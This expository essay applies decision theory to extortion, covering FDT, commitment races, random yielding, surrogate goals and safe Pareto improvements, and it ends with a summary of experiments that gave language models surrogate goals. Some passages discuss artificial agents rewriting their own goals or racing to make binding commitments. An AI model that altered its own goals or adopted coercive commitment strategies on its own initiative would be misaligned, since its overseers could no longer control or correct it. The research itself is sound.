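Accuracy alone may not be enough reason to refuse under FDT either. MacAskill points out that a predictor can do better than chance without modelling anyone's reasoning. If Scots tend to choose one way and the English another, the predictor can just ask where people come from. Suppose the stranger has noticed that florists usually pay, and the shopkeeper is a florist. He would have written to her whatever she decides, because he was predicting from her trade. On the most natural reading of FDT, his prediction is only statistically correlated with her choice, so she should ignore the correlation and pay.

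The line between modelling someone and noticing a pattern is also unclear. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that prints a minus sign exactly when ours does not. Whether it does the same sum as ours depends on what the sign means to its users, and he doubts that any further fact settles which procedure it is running. If he is right, there may be no fact about whether the stranger ran the shopkeeper's procedure in his head.

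Schwarz adds that under FDT the target has to suppose that a fixed procedure had a different output, which is like supposing that a sum had a different answer. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false supposition of that kind. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general method for working out what would change, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. The intended answer is clear enough when a blackmailer studies her victim's reasoning closely, but most real extortionists don't fit that case, and for them it isn't clear.

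### When the target doesn't know whether anyone predicted her

The shopkeeper can't check how the stranger chose her. Suppose a share q of possible threateners are perfect predictors, who write only to people who would pay. The rest threaten everyone and punish everyone who refuses. She loses 1 if she pays again and 9 if she refuses a real threat.

If she is disposed to pay, both kinds of threatener write to her and she loses 1 whichever she meets. If she is disposed to refuse, the predictors leave her alone and the others cost her 9, so her average loss is 9 × (1 − q). Refusing is the better policy only when q exceeds 8/9, or about 89 per cent. (The threshold was slightly higher before because an inaccurate predictor sometimes overlooked a person who would have paid. Here nobody overlooks her.)

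With the shopkeeper's figures, q would have to exceed 95 per cent if the threateners who write to everyone always carry out their threats, and 50 per cent if they carry out only one in ten. Both percentages are shares of the people who might threaten her, before any of them has decided whether to write.

A committed refuser who receives a threatening letter can infer that the sender threatens everyone, because a perfect predictor would not have written to her. Her policy of refusing did not deter him, and refusing now will leave her 9 worse off, so making an exception for him is tempting.

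But an exception for letters that reach her covers every letter she could answer. If she always pays because she reasons that the writer can't have predicted her, the predictors will foresee this and write to her. She can make a useful exception only if the letters differ. She might pay in response to a circular addressed to "the owner" and refuse a letter that shows the writer has studied her, though this would stop working once the predictors started sending circulars.

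### Gauthier's two answers

Gauthier changed his mind about threats, and his reasoning about people who make them also applies to a target who intends to refuse. According to MacIntosh, Gauthier held in 1984 that an intention is rational if forming it gives the best expected result, and that an act is rational if it carries out such an intention. So if it was rational for a leader to form an intention to retaliate, it would also be rational to carry it out.

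By 1994 he had added a stricter test, under which carrying out an intention is rational only if you still expect to end up better off than if you had never formed it. If someone did you a favour because you promised to return it, keeping that promise can pass the test, since without it you would not have received the favour. Retaliating after deterrence has failed can't pass the test.

Suppose a target loses 1 by paying and 9 by refusing, and the threatener correctly predicts which she would do 95 per cent of the time. On the 1984 theory, she should intend to refuse, because that cuts her average loss from 0.95 to 0.45, and she should carry out the intention if a threat comes. On the 1994 theory, she should pay once the threat comes, because she would lose 9 by refusing and would have lost only 1 if she had never formed the intention. Gauthier also thought that nobody can rationally intend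 to do something irrational, so on this theory she couldn't rationally have intended to refuse.

In a 2013 article in *Ethics*, MacIntosh objects that the 1984 theory has a "reversion problem". If it is rational to have whatever disposition serves the target best, then once the letter arrives, that disposition is a readiness to pay. The target will switch to it, and a threatener who expects this will write to her. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that an FDT agent would not switch, because even with the letter in her hand she takes into account the extra threats that an agent who switches would attract. This avoids the reversion problem, but only because she never treats the letter's arrival as settled, a step Schwarz rejects.

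MacIntosh argues that the 1994 theory makes conflicting demands. It forbids the target to intend to refuse, but it also requires her to take any step that would make her life go better. His example of such a step is arranging to be brainwashed into wanting to carry out the threat. For the target, the equivalent would be arranging to be brainwashed into wanting to refuse. The theory requires this because it would benefit her, but also forbids it because it would make her intend to refuse.

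His own proposal, that agents should change what they care about, is close to one of Schwarz's. Schwarz suggests that if Donald had enough pride, he would rather take Stormy down with him than submit. In the numerical example, a target who hated giving in so much that paying felt worse than a loss of 9 would refuse under plain CDT, even after the letter came. Accurate predictors would therefore leave her alone. Schwarz says he would design an agent for a world like ours with CDT and feelings about other people, rather than with FDT.

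Pride or a temper seems the most realistic way for a person to become a refuser, since people do have these feelings and others can sometimes see them. But this works only for someone who already has the feeling or can acquire it in time. A shopkeeper without much pride can't decide to have some when she opens the threatening letter, just as someone offered money to intend to drink a toxin can't form that intention just by wanting the money. Pride would also make her refuse a man who threatens everyone, even though her refusal does nothing to deter him.

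### Roko's basilisk

Sometimes the target infers a threat that nobody has sent. In July 2010 Roko Mijic, a user of LessWrong, suggested that a future artificial superintelligence, otherwise benevolent, might punish people who had known that it could exist and had not helped to build it. In this thought experiment, now known as Roko's basilisk, the target predicts an agent that doesn't exist yet and is supposed to give in because that agent would have a reason to punish those who didn't. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the site, deleted the post and banned discussion of it for five years, but he also rejected the argument. Once such an agent exists, punishing people can't change whether they helped to build it, so the agent would gain nothing by doing so. It could still punish as a matter of policy, just as an FDT agent refuses as a matter of policy, but that policy would be worth having only if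 people in the past could predict it and would give in because of it. Yudkowsky argued that this sort of blackmail would require knowledge of the future agent that humans don't have, and people who would refuse anyway give it no reason to adopt the policy.

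## Which demands count as threats, and what if the threatener commits first?

To follow a rule of never yielding to threats, an agent has to know which demands are threats. A blackmailer wants 1,000 dollars for not publishing some photographs. A lender writes that it will repossess a house unless the owner catches up on her mortgage. A seller won't take less than 20 dollars for a lamp. A boulder is rolling towards a car. Resisting the blackmailer might be wise, but the homeowner will lose her house if she ignores the lender, and the driver facing the boulder should get out of its way.

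One proposed test is whether the other side would do the same thing if it had no hope of influencing you. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* suggested a version of this test. A blackmailer would leave the photographs in a drawer, because publishing them takes trouble and earns him nothing. A lender would still foreclose, because it can sell the house to recover its money, and a rolling boulder would keep rolling. By this test, only the blackmailer is making a threat.

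The seller is harder to classify. If another customer will pay 20 dollars, he would turn down 15 in any case. But if nobody else wants the lamp and it is worth only 12 dollars to him, he would rather have 15 dollars than the lamp, and he is holding out only to make you pay more. By this test he is making a threat, even though he threatens only to keep his own lamp.

The lender isn't always a clear case either. Suppose the house is so run-down that it would sell for 15,000 dollars, and repossessing it would cost 20,000. The lender would lose 5,000 dollars by taking the house, and would take it only to keep other borrowers paying. Its letter is now a threat, but an owner who ignores it for that reason will still lose the house. Criminal punishment raises the same problem. Keeping a thief in prison costs the state money, and the state does it partly to deter other people. A thief who refused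 on principle to give in to such threats would go to prison, and the state would still punish the next thief.

### The test needs the stranger's motives

Suppose a child is drowning, and a man says he will pull her out only if you give him 1,000 dollars. Whether this is extortion depends on what he would do if he thought you couldn't be persuaded to pay. If he would save her anyway, he is extorting money from you, but if he cares nothing for children and would walk on, he is selling you a service. He says the same thing in both cases, so you can't tell from his words which he is doing.

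If the shopkeeper refuses only threats, whether she pays depends on whether the letter is a threat or something closer to an offer. Suppose she puts r at 10 per cent and s at zero. She might believe that one such stranger in ten enjoys wrecking shops but would give up the pleasure for 1,000 dollars. By the test, that stranger is making her an offer, and she should pay because a policy of refusing would not have kept him away. Or she might believe that one stranger in ten has committed himself to punishing refusals because he expects most shopkeepers to pay. That stranger is making a threat, and he might never have written if he had known that she would refuse. Her estimates of C, H, r and s are the same in both cases, so she can't use them to tell which case she is in.

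Threateners would also have a reason to change their motives if everyone used this test. The commenter who proposed it noticed that they could gain by becoming sadistic, because their threats would then look like offers. The commenter's answer was to go back a step, and consider whether the stranger would have become a sadist if he hadn't expected people to respond. Similarly, a boulder that someone pushed down the hill because drivers swerve is part of a threat, while one that the rain loosened is not. But the shopkeeper now has to know how the stranger came by his motives as well as what they are. (A driver should probably swerve first.)

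### Defaults and fair shares

*Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* instead defines blackmail relative to a default outcome. A blackmailer leaves you with two options that are both worse for you than the default, one of which benefits him. In a trade, the deal on offer is better for you than the default. If the default is that the stranger never writes, his letter is blackmail, because she now has to either lose 1,000 dollars or risk losing 20,000. If the default is that no sale takes place, the man with the lamp is bargaining.

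This gives the usual answer about the lamp, but somebody has to choose the default. The lender is blackmailing the homeowner if the default is that she keeps her house without paying, but not if it is that both sides keep to the loan agreement. The post's author also wonders why the default should matter once the demand has arrived and the default is no longer possible. The author suggests that "blackmail" may simply be the feeling people get when their minds have decided, by some process they don't understand, that they shouldn't cooperate. In that case, "don't respond to blackmail" is sound advice, but people still need a way to work out which demands to refuse.

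Several commenters proposed defaults based on what people expect or what morality requires. If the man by the pond ought to rescue the child for free, charging 1,000 dollars is extortion, even though the child would have drowned if he had stayed at home. But people disagree about what others owe them. When firefighters strike, for example, the city and the union each accuse the other of endangering the public.

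The definitions can also conflict. One commenter mentions nineteenth-century railway companies that fitted uncomfortable benches in third class so that passengers would buy second-class tickets. The benches resemble a threat under the first test, because the companies made the seats worse only to influence people, but a hard bench is still a benefit compared with a default of no train at all.

Another commenter distinguished threats from trades by what yielding encourages. Paying a blackmailer encourages people to dig up your secrets, while buying from a trader encourages people to stock things you want. A demand is a threat if you would rather the person making it had picked someone else. This test is easier for the shopkeeper to apply because she only needs to know what other people would do if they learned that she pays. It is less useful when the demand comes in a single letter that nobody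 else will ever hear about.

A fair split could replace the default, so that anyone who demands more than a fair share counts as a threatener. But mathematical rules for fairness can give different splits. Suppose a florist and a baker can save 1,200 dollars by ordering supplies together, but the florist's order is too small for her to receive more than 600 of it. The Nash bargaining solution picks the split with the largest product of the two gains, which is 600 dollars each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have received, which is 400 dollars for the florist and 800 for the baker. If the florist demands 600 and the baker demands 800, each demand is fair under one rule but counts as a threat under the other.

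In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) imagines two AIs that have each resolved to punish bullies heavily. One uses the Nash solution to decide what counts as bullying, and the other uses Kalai-Smorodinsky. When they meet years later, they go to war, although both only wanted to protect themselves.

### If the stranger ignores her policy

Suppose the shopkeeper knows that the letter is a threat and has decided never to pay. FDT's argument for refusing relied on the blackmailer predicting his victim's policy before choosing his own. But the stranger could choose his policy without predicting hers. He might resolve to write to every shop in the street and wreck any that refuses.

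Suppose each side either fixes its policy or adapts to the other. A fixed shopkeeper refuses every demand, while an adaptive one pays if she would otherwise suffer the damage. A fixed stranger threatens everyone and punishes every refusal, while an adaptive one threatens only people he expects to pay and does not punish them if they refuse. The table gives the shopkeeper's result in dollars and then the stranger's, assuming each knows whether the other is fixed or adaptive when they meet.

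| | Stranger adapts | Stranger is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper adapts | 0, 0 | −1,000, +1,000 |
| Shopkeeper is fixed | 0, 0 | −20,000, −500 |

(When both adapt, she knows that he would do nothing after a refusal, so she wouldn't pay and he doesn't write.)

If the shop owner is fixed on refusing and the stranger adapts, he leaves her alone. If he is fixed on his threat and she adapts, she pays him 1,000 dollars. If both are fixed, she loses her shop and he loses 500 dollars. So the advice to fix a policy and let the other side adjust is as useful to him as to her.

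In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) argues against the view that a commitment to fair demands would solve the problem. People who hold this view assume that the other side will look at their policy and choose the best response. But they refuse to respond that way to the other side's policy, because they don't want anyone to exploit them. They therefore can't be very confident that the other side won't refuse too.

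DiGiovanni doubts that very capable agents would reason so alike that when one decides to make only fair demands, the others do the same. Two agents can accept the same decision theory and still model a situation differently or notice different evidence, especially if they learned to bargain against different opponents. Agents may also have to bargain before they are that capable.

Having both sides follow the policy they would have wanted to commit to earlier doesn't solve the problem. DiGiovanni points out that two agents who ignore each other's demands, to avoid weakening their own positions, are again playing Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. Each driver has a reason to keep going if he expects the other to swerve, and their expectations about who will swerve may differ.

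### Commitments nobody can see

Suppose neither side can see the other's policy before choosing its own. If a share q of shopkeepers are fixed refusers, a fixed stranger makes an average of 1,000 × (1 − q) − 500 × q dollars per letter, which is a profit as long as q is below two-thirds. If a share f of strangers are fixed, a shopkeeper can expect to lose 1,000 × f dollars by adapting and 20,000 × f dollars by always refusing, so always refusing is worse for her if any strangers are fixed.

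A policy of refusal can help her only by changing what strangers do, so they must know about it or infer it. Even then, as with the threateners who predict her, it must deter more than 95 per cent of the fixed strangers who would otherwise have written.

A shopkeeper who would refuse to give in to threats could put a sign in the window saying so, but so could one who would pay at once. An artificial agent that rewrote its goals to resist blackmail would also need to convince other agents that it had done so. According to *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, the change helps only if other agents can at least partly observe it. The ability to rewrite its own goals can also make an agent's reputation less convincing. If it could win back trust by visibly changing its goals, it would have less to lose by breaking its word.

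Not being able to hear the other side can be an advantage too. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, a LessWrong review of Schelling's book, describes two people who parachute into unknown mountains and must find each other. One deliberately breaks his radio so that it can transmit but not receive. He announces his location and waits there, while the other climbs for two days to reach him.

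The shopkeeper could try something similar by returning all letters from strangers unopened. If the stranger knew this, he would have no reason to write. If he didn't know, he might take the returned letter as a refusal and wreck the shop. The shopkeeper might also miss a letter from her bank.

The stranger can avoid information as well. A driver in Chicken can show that he means to keep going by throwing his steering wheel out the window, but this achieves nothing if the other driver is blindfolded. Similarly, a stranger who has resolved not to find out which shopkeepers refuse will never see the sign in the shopkeeper's window.

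### Racing to commit

If each side wants the other to adapt, each has a reason to commit first. Kokotajlo calls this a commitment race. It affects agents who care only about the consequences of what they do next, and not about how they came to face the choice. Such agents will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and will themselves give in to credible threats unless they are worried enough about their reputation.

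Who goes first in a commitment race depends on what each agent has learned about the other when it decides, not necessarily on who commits earlier in time. If the stranger commits on Monday and the shopkeeper commits on Tuesday without having heard about it, neither commitment influences the other, and the two still clash. An agent who waits to learn more may discover that the other side has already committed and then have to adapt. Kokotajlo worries that agents will therefore commit before thinking carefully about what to commit to.

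In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes a race of this kind between two people on a desert island. The first makes himself someone who always carries out his threats, even when this is worse for him. He then makes the second man his slave by threatening to destroy the island with a bomb. The slave turns himself into someone who always ignores threats, and his master can see the change. This frees him, but only because his master had not thought to threaten in advance to ignore any such change.

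One day the master forgets, and threatens to blow up the island unless he gets a coconut. The former slave refuses, and they both die. Parfit thinks it was rational for the slave to become someone who ignores threats, but irrational to withhold the coconut.

Kokotajlo isn't sure that commitment races are a serious problem, and concedes that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. But he thinks artificial agents could make stronger and more credible commitments than people can, since they might only have to alter their own code. His example of a person who couldn't commit to a threat is a friend who, as a toddler, used to tell her parents she would hold her breath until they gave her candy.

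A later post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), originally argued that a superintelligence could resist influence by making its own commitment before modelling the other side. Within days the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposal might stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from growing into a disaster.

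### Nuking rocks

Yudkowsky argues that a rational agent should always do at least as well as a rock, because an agent doing worse could behave like one. He makes an exception for opponents who will accept a loss to punish particular ways of making decisions. In his example, quoted in *Game theory of “Nuclear Prisoner’s Dilemma”* (2025), each player in a prisoner's dilemma has a third option, Nuke, which leaves both players with −100.

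With the payoffs used earlier, mutual defection gives each player 1, while defecting on a cooperator gives the defector 3 and the cooperator nothing. A bully can therefore announce that he will defect, and that he will press Nuke unless his opponent cooperates. Someone who responds to threats will cooperate and get nothing. But a rock that always defects gets 1, because the bully has no reason to nuke an opponent he can't influence. (*Blackmail, Nukes and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, an earlier post that credits the example to Yudkowsky, writes out the bully's strategy as a list of replies to each possible move.)

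Yudkowsky thinks an agent should be able to respond to offers that benefit both sides, such as a proposal to move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, but that "it doesn't benefit from building into itself a capacity to respond to threats."

*Game theory of “Nuclear Prisoner’s Dilemma”* replies with the example of a bully who nukes rocks anyway. He is willing to nuke a rock occasionally to show his other victims that turning into one won't save them. Against him, a rock gets −100, while a player who surrenders gets 0. The post asks whether Yudkowsky would really advise someone to hold out against a bully who has himself become a rock.

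The bully fits Yudkowsky's exception, so the claim still holds. It would be much less reassuring if such bullies were common, but with these payoffs they probably wouldn't be. Compared with mutual defection, the bully gains 2 from each victim who surrenders and loses 101 for each rock he nukes, so he needs at least 51 extra surrenders per rock. The stranger needs far fewer successes, because each payment brings him 1,000 dollars and each wrecked shop costs him 500, so one extra payment covers two refusals.

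### Who is watching

The bully's plan depends on having other victims. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* describes an extortionist with 20 targets who might even hope that one of them resists, because carrying out that threat would show the other 19 that he is serious. If the stranger wrecks the shopkeeper's shop in front of 19 others, he comes out ahead if this brings in even one extra payment. Her reputation for refusing may not protect her, because he is doing it to get her neighbours to pay.

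The advantage shifts to the target when one target faces many possible threateners. A government that refuses one kidnapper may discourage the next, and a kidnapper with no other governments to threaten has nobody to impress by killing his hostage. With one threatener and one target, as in the Cold War, neither side has an audience, and the outcome depends on the individuals, according to the post. When there are many of each, several patterns can be stable. Most cases are probably of this kind, since most extortionists can find another victim and most victims can expect threats from someone else.

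An audience has the opposite effect on the man selling the lamp, because customers will go elsewhere if he becomes known for ruining deals out of spite. Shopkeepers can't opt out of receiving threats in the same way. A commenter on the post mentioned Walmart, which had pressed its suppliers for very low prices. The author replied that a refusal to buy is closer to extortion if a small supplier has nobody else to sell to.

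Targets can also act together. If the stranger threatens 20 shops and punishes every refusal, he loses money once 14 of them refuse, since six payments bring in 6,000 dollars and wrecking 14 shops costs him 7,000. If he expects this, he won't make the threats. But if he has already committed himself, the 14 owners who refuse lose 280,000 dollars in total, and each can save 19,000 by paying instead. The compensation fund described earlier would make it easier for them to refuse.

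A clash also harms the shopkeeper 40 times as much as it harms the stranger, so the stranger can tolerate misjudging people much more often than she can. DiGiovanni, however, expects capable agents to avoid most disastrous conflicts, because more kinds of agents will accept a fair demand than an aggressive one. He warns that an agent might still make an aggressive demand if it didn't much mind a fight and was confident that the other side would back down.

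Some researchers are trying to make clashes less harmful, without settling who should give way. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, is about arrangements that would leave every party better off if they all adopted one. The shopkeeper and the stranger might agree, for example, that he will break one window whenever he would otherwise have wrecked the shop. But if refusing does her less harm, she will be more willing to refuse, so he may do better without the agreement. DiGiovanni raises this difficulty about a similar proposal. She could promise to refuse no more often than she would have without the agreement, but the stranger would then have to verify what she would have done.

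## Can an agent yield some of the time without inviting threats?

A shopkeeper who always pays makes threats profitable, but if she never pays, she loses her shop whenever she meets a stranger who punishes every refusal regardless of her policy. Yudkowsky described a policy between the two in a work of online fiction, and Mikhail Samin extended it to threats in a LessWrong post. The target yields at random, just rarely enough that the threatener would do better on average to leave her alone.

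### Dividing ten dollars

The policy comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide 10 dollars and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, both get nothing. Suppose the responder thinks 5 dollars each is fair. If she accepts every offer, a proposer who knows this will offer her almost nothing. If she rejects every offer below 5 dollars, a proposer who knows this does best to offer 5, but she gets nothing from a proposer who offers 4 dollars, even if he honestly thought 4 dollars was fair.

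She can do better by accepting an offer of 4 with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer would keep 6 dollars, so he can expect slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5, and he would have done better to offer 5. She still gets her 4 dollars about five times in six. For an offer of x dollars, the probability has to be just below 5/(10 − x):

| Offer | Proposer would keep | She accepts just under | Her average |
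|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 83% | 3.33 |
| 3 | 7 | 71% | 2.14 |
| 2 | 8 | 63% | 1.25 |
| 1 | 9 | 56% | 0.56 |

The proposer's average is just under 5 in every row. In Yudkowsky's story, where children divide 12 sweets, the responder subtracts a little more from the probability of accepting as the offer gets worse, so a greedier proposer does slightly worse than a less greedy one. The children reject offers only so that nobody has a reason to misjudge what is fair on purpose. A proposer who made an honest mistake knows that the rejection isn't revenge.

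A commenter on Samin's post suggested a simpler rule of accepting with a probability equal to the share on offer, so 40 per cent for an offer of 4 out of 10. The proposer's best offer is still 5, but the responder would turn down half of all fair offers, as well as many more of the unfair ones.

### Crashing three times in a hundred

Samin applies the same idea to Chicken. In his version, each driver loses 100 in a crash. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5. If both swerve, neither gains or loses. A fair arrangement would be to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each driver 2 on average.

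Suppose the other driver has committed himself to holding out. If the target swerves with probability p, he can expect

5p − 100(1 − p)

which is less than 2 when p is below about 97.1 per cent. Samin has her swerve 97 per cent of the time. The threatener then averages 1.85, so he would have done better to accept the coin toss. The target averages −3.97.

She would lose only 1 if she always swerved, so the policy is worthwhile only if it changes what other drivers do. She does better with it if about half of the drivers who would threaten someone who always swerves agree to the coin toss once they know her policy. If her policy were never to swerve, about 97 per cent of them would have to agree. Random yielding doesn't answer the objection that a threatener can ignore her policy as easily as she ignores his, but she loses much less on average when she meets someone who does.

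Samin would yield with the same probability whether the other driver is open to persuasion or has already thrown away his steering wheel, since otherwise the other driver would gain by throwing it away.

The policy is hard to keep. Three times in a hundred, she has to refuse and lose 100 when she could yield and lose 1. If she rolls the dice again whenever that happens, she is in effect always yielding. Other drivers also have to know her policy. One commenter asked how anybody could announce such a procedure in real life without people accusing them of gambling with lives. Another thought that published statistics on past decisions might serve instead, but the shopkeeper has received only one letter and has no statistics to publish.

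### When the threatener's losses are unknown

The 97 per cent figure depends on the threatener losing 100 in a crash. If he lost only 10, a target who swerves 97 per cent of the time would give him an average of 4.55, and he should threaten her. To bring his average below 2, she would have to swerve less than 80 per cent of the time, and her own average would then fall to about −21.

In general, let G be what the threatener gains if the target yields, K what he loses if she refuses, and F what he would get without making a threat. The target has to yield with a probability below

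(F + K) / (G + K)

Suppose a driver playing chicken can't tell her opponents apart, but half would lose 100 in a crash and half would lose 10. If they all respond to her policy, swerving just under 80 per cent of the time deters them all and gives her a payoff of 2. Swerving 97 per cent of the time deters only those who would lose 100, and her average payoff is about −1. But if more than about 15 per cent of drivers hold out whatever she does, the higher rate is better for her, because she loses so much in each crash.

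She can't rely on what threateners tell her, either. A threatener usually wants to seem barely bothered by the prospect of a crash, but against this policy he gains by convincing her that a crash would ruin him, because she will then swerve more often.

Samin advises an agent to refuse if it knows nothing about the other side's payoffs. If it knows a little, it can yield with a probability low enough that it is certain this doesn't reward the threat. Either way, the agent first has to work out whether it faces a threat or something more like the rolling boulder.

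If the stranger always carries out his threat, the shopkeeper can pay at most a third of the time without making threats profitable, since a payment brings him 1,000 dollars and wrecking the shop costs him 500. The same calculation gave 20 per cent in the bluffing game, but here she would choose the rate deliberately.

But if he wrecks the shop after only one refusal in ten, each refusal costs him 50 dollars on average, and she must pay less than 5 per cent of the time to keep his threats unprofitable. Her expected cost when a letter comes is about 1,950 dollars, compared with 2,000 if she always refuses. So random yielding helps most when a clash would be a disaster for the threatener too, and hardly helps when he risks little more than the cost of postage.

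### Disputed fairness and second offers

The policy also requires the target to know what a fair outcome is, and the other side may disagree. If the proposer believes he deserves 6 of the 10 dollars and the responder believes she deserves 5, about one deal in six fails, which seems tolerable. If each believes they deserve 9, the proposer offers 1, the responder accepts just under one time in nine, and about eight deals in nine fail.

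A commenter made a similar point about real negotiations, which involve many more issues than one sum of money. If neither side in such a negotiation ever changes its mind about what is fair, yielding at random could be almost as destructive as never yielding. Changing your mind after too many rejections might help, but it could also reward people who hold out. In Yudkowsky's story, the children gradually converge on a shared idea of fairness. Samin thinks this is all right among children, but an agent dealing with strangers very unlike itself probably shouldn't revise its idea of fairness, and certainly not towards a lopsided one.

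Repeated offers cause another problem. Suppose the responder treats each offer separately. The proposer can start by offering 1 dollar, which she accepts about 56 per cent of the time, and add a dollar after each refusal, up to 5. They always reach a deal, but he averages about 8.33 dollars and she averages about 1.67.

She might resolve that once she has rejected an unfair offer, she will accept only a fair one. Samin points out that this doesn't work either, because a proposer who offers 1 dollar gets 9 about half the time and 5 the rest of the time, an average of about 7. He suggests that she reject every opening offer, haggle until the other side won't go any further, and randomise only whether she accepts that last offer.

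The commenter who raised the problem wasn't satisfied, because people sometimes have good reasons for improving an offer. A buyer may walk away, discover that his other options are worse than he thought, and come back with more money. A seller who refuses to reopen the negotiation loses a deal that would have suited them both, but being willing to reopen it gives other buyers a reason to start low. She often can't tell whether a buyer has learned something new or started low on purpose.

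A threatener could exploit this with even less effort by sending repeated threats. If the shopkeeper has a one-in-three chance of paying each time and the stranger writes every week without ever touching the shop, he has a 70 per cent chance of being paid by the third letter. To prevent this, she would have to decide at random once for each threatener and keep to the result, but an anonymous stranger can pretend to be someone new.

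### Giving the threatener something harmless to threaten

Random yielding reduces how often threats are carried out, but not the harm they do when they are. A different proposal is meant to prevent anyone from getting hurt when a threat is carried out. According to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it "surrogate goals" in a blog post the following year. Yudkowsky had a similar idea independently.

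Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) give an example of a surrogate goal in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. Bob lets an AI agent make business decisions for him. Alice threatens to spend 100 dollars on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob therefore makes his agent care just as much about Alice burning 100 dollars of her own money as about the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. She has the same chance of getting what she wants, and carrying out the threat would cost her the same. But if the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

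The shopkeeper could try this with a manager who answers her letters. Wrecking the shop would cost the stranger 500 dollars, so the manager has to mind the stranger burning 500 dollars as much as he would mind the damage. With r at 10 per cent and s at zero, a refusal would cost the shopkeeper 2,000 dollars on average if the stranger threatened the shop, and nothing if he threatened to burn his money. Surrogate goals protect her only when the manager refuses, because if he pays, she loses 1,000 dollars whichever threat the stranger made. They also don't work on a stranger who enjoys wrecking shops, because he wouldn't get the same enjoyment from burning money.

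Surrogate goals have two advantages over the random policy. The threatener has no reason to resist them, because they don't make threats less profitable, and they don't require anyone to agree on what is fair.

### Why the stranger has to believe it

The arrangement works only if the threatener believes the agent cares as much about the substitute as about the original harm. But the shopkeeper would be better off if her manager only pretended to care about burned money, because he could then refuse every threat to burn it at no risk to her. A stranger who suspected this would go back to threatening the shop.

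Even a threatener who believes the agent has a surrogate goal has no reason to threaten that goal rather than the real business, since both threats work equally well. Bob could give Alice, the threatener, a reason to switch to the harmless threat by making his agent slightly less willing to yield to threats against the real business. But, as Oesterheld and colleagues point out, a threatener too incompetent to notice the surrogate goal will then face more refusals, and may do real damage.

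The shopkeeper might also give her manager stricter instructions about paying because she expects the arrangement to protect her. As with the agreement to break only one window, the stranger would struggle to verify how she would have bargained without the arrangement. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals might avoid this problem because the other side could inspect the change to the agent's goals, but leaves the question open.

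The order of events may also matter. If the agent already has its surrogate goal when it decides how hard to bargain, it has something to lose from the new threats. But if the shopkeeper sets the bargaining policy beforehand, knowing that the new threats can't hurt her, she has an incentive to make it tough. So surrogate goals might work only if people adopt them before making any other commitments. A developer could also rule them out by accident, for instance by forbidding an AI to change its goals without human approval, even when it can't reach any humans.

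A human manager can't decide to care about a bonfire, just as nobody can become proud when a threatening letter arrives. An artificial agent is a better candidate for adopting such a concern if other people can inspect its goals, but the stranger in the shopkeeper example would still have to inspect them.

### Improving a clash without settling who wins

Surrogate goals are one example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change meant to leave every party better off whatever strategies they started with. Another is for agents to bargain exactly as before but agree to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) develops a version called renegotiation, for agents that act through computer programs. If two programs' original demands would have clashed, they switch to an outcome that is better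 for both.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on Chicken. With their payoffs, a coin toss for who swerves is worth 3 to each player. But a player who expects to win would get 5 by daring, and if both expect to win, neither will accept the toss. So they leave the original contest in place and improve each of its results:

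| First player, second player | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The extra value comes from an option the second player would never normally choose, which is to concede, giving the first player 8 and herself nothing. In the new game, if he dares and she swerves, she must concede and he must give her 3 of his 8. If both dare, they crash only five times in 12 and otherwise both swerve.

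Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so both players face the same strategic problem as before and should play it the same way. A player who was sure of winning by daring still expects 5. Both players can therefore agree to the new game without settling who would have won the old one.

This requires binding joint commitments and a way to transfer value between the players. Two companies with good lawyers might manage it, but the shopkeeper can't sign an enforceable contract with a man whose name she doesn't know, and he has good reason not to tell her his name.

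### How language models answer threats

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether they could give surrogate goals to language models. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. A third version of each scenario contained a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. The researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often a model gave in.

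They compared four methods:

- A simple prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trained the model on examples of the right behaviour.
- A three-step method used separate prompts to detect a threat to burn money, rewrite it as the ordinary threat, and answer the rewritten version.
- A variant of the three-step method used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

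The three-step method keeps the prompts separate so that the model giving the final answer is never shown that the threat was harmless. That information might make the model less likely to yield, which would defeat the purpose.

Fine-tuning came closest to making models treat the two threats alike. The three-step method was just behind, and the simple prompt was far worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios where someone could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' behaviour by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points at most. Fine-tuning changed it by about 9 points, and the simple prompt by more than 10 when models couldn't reason step by step before answering.

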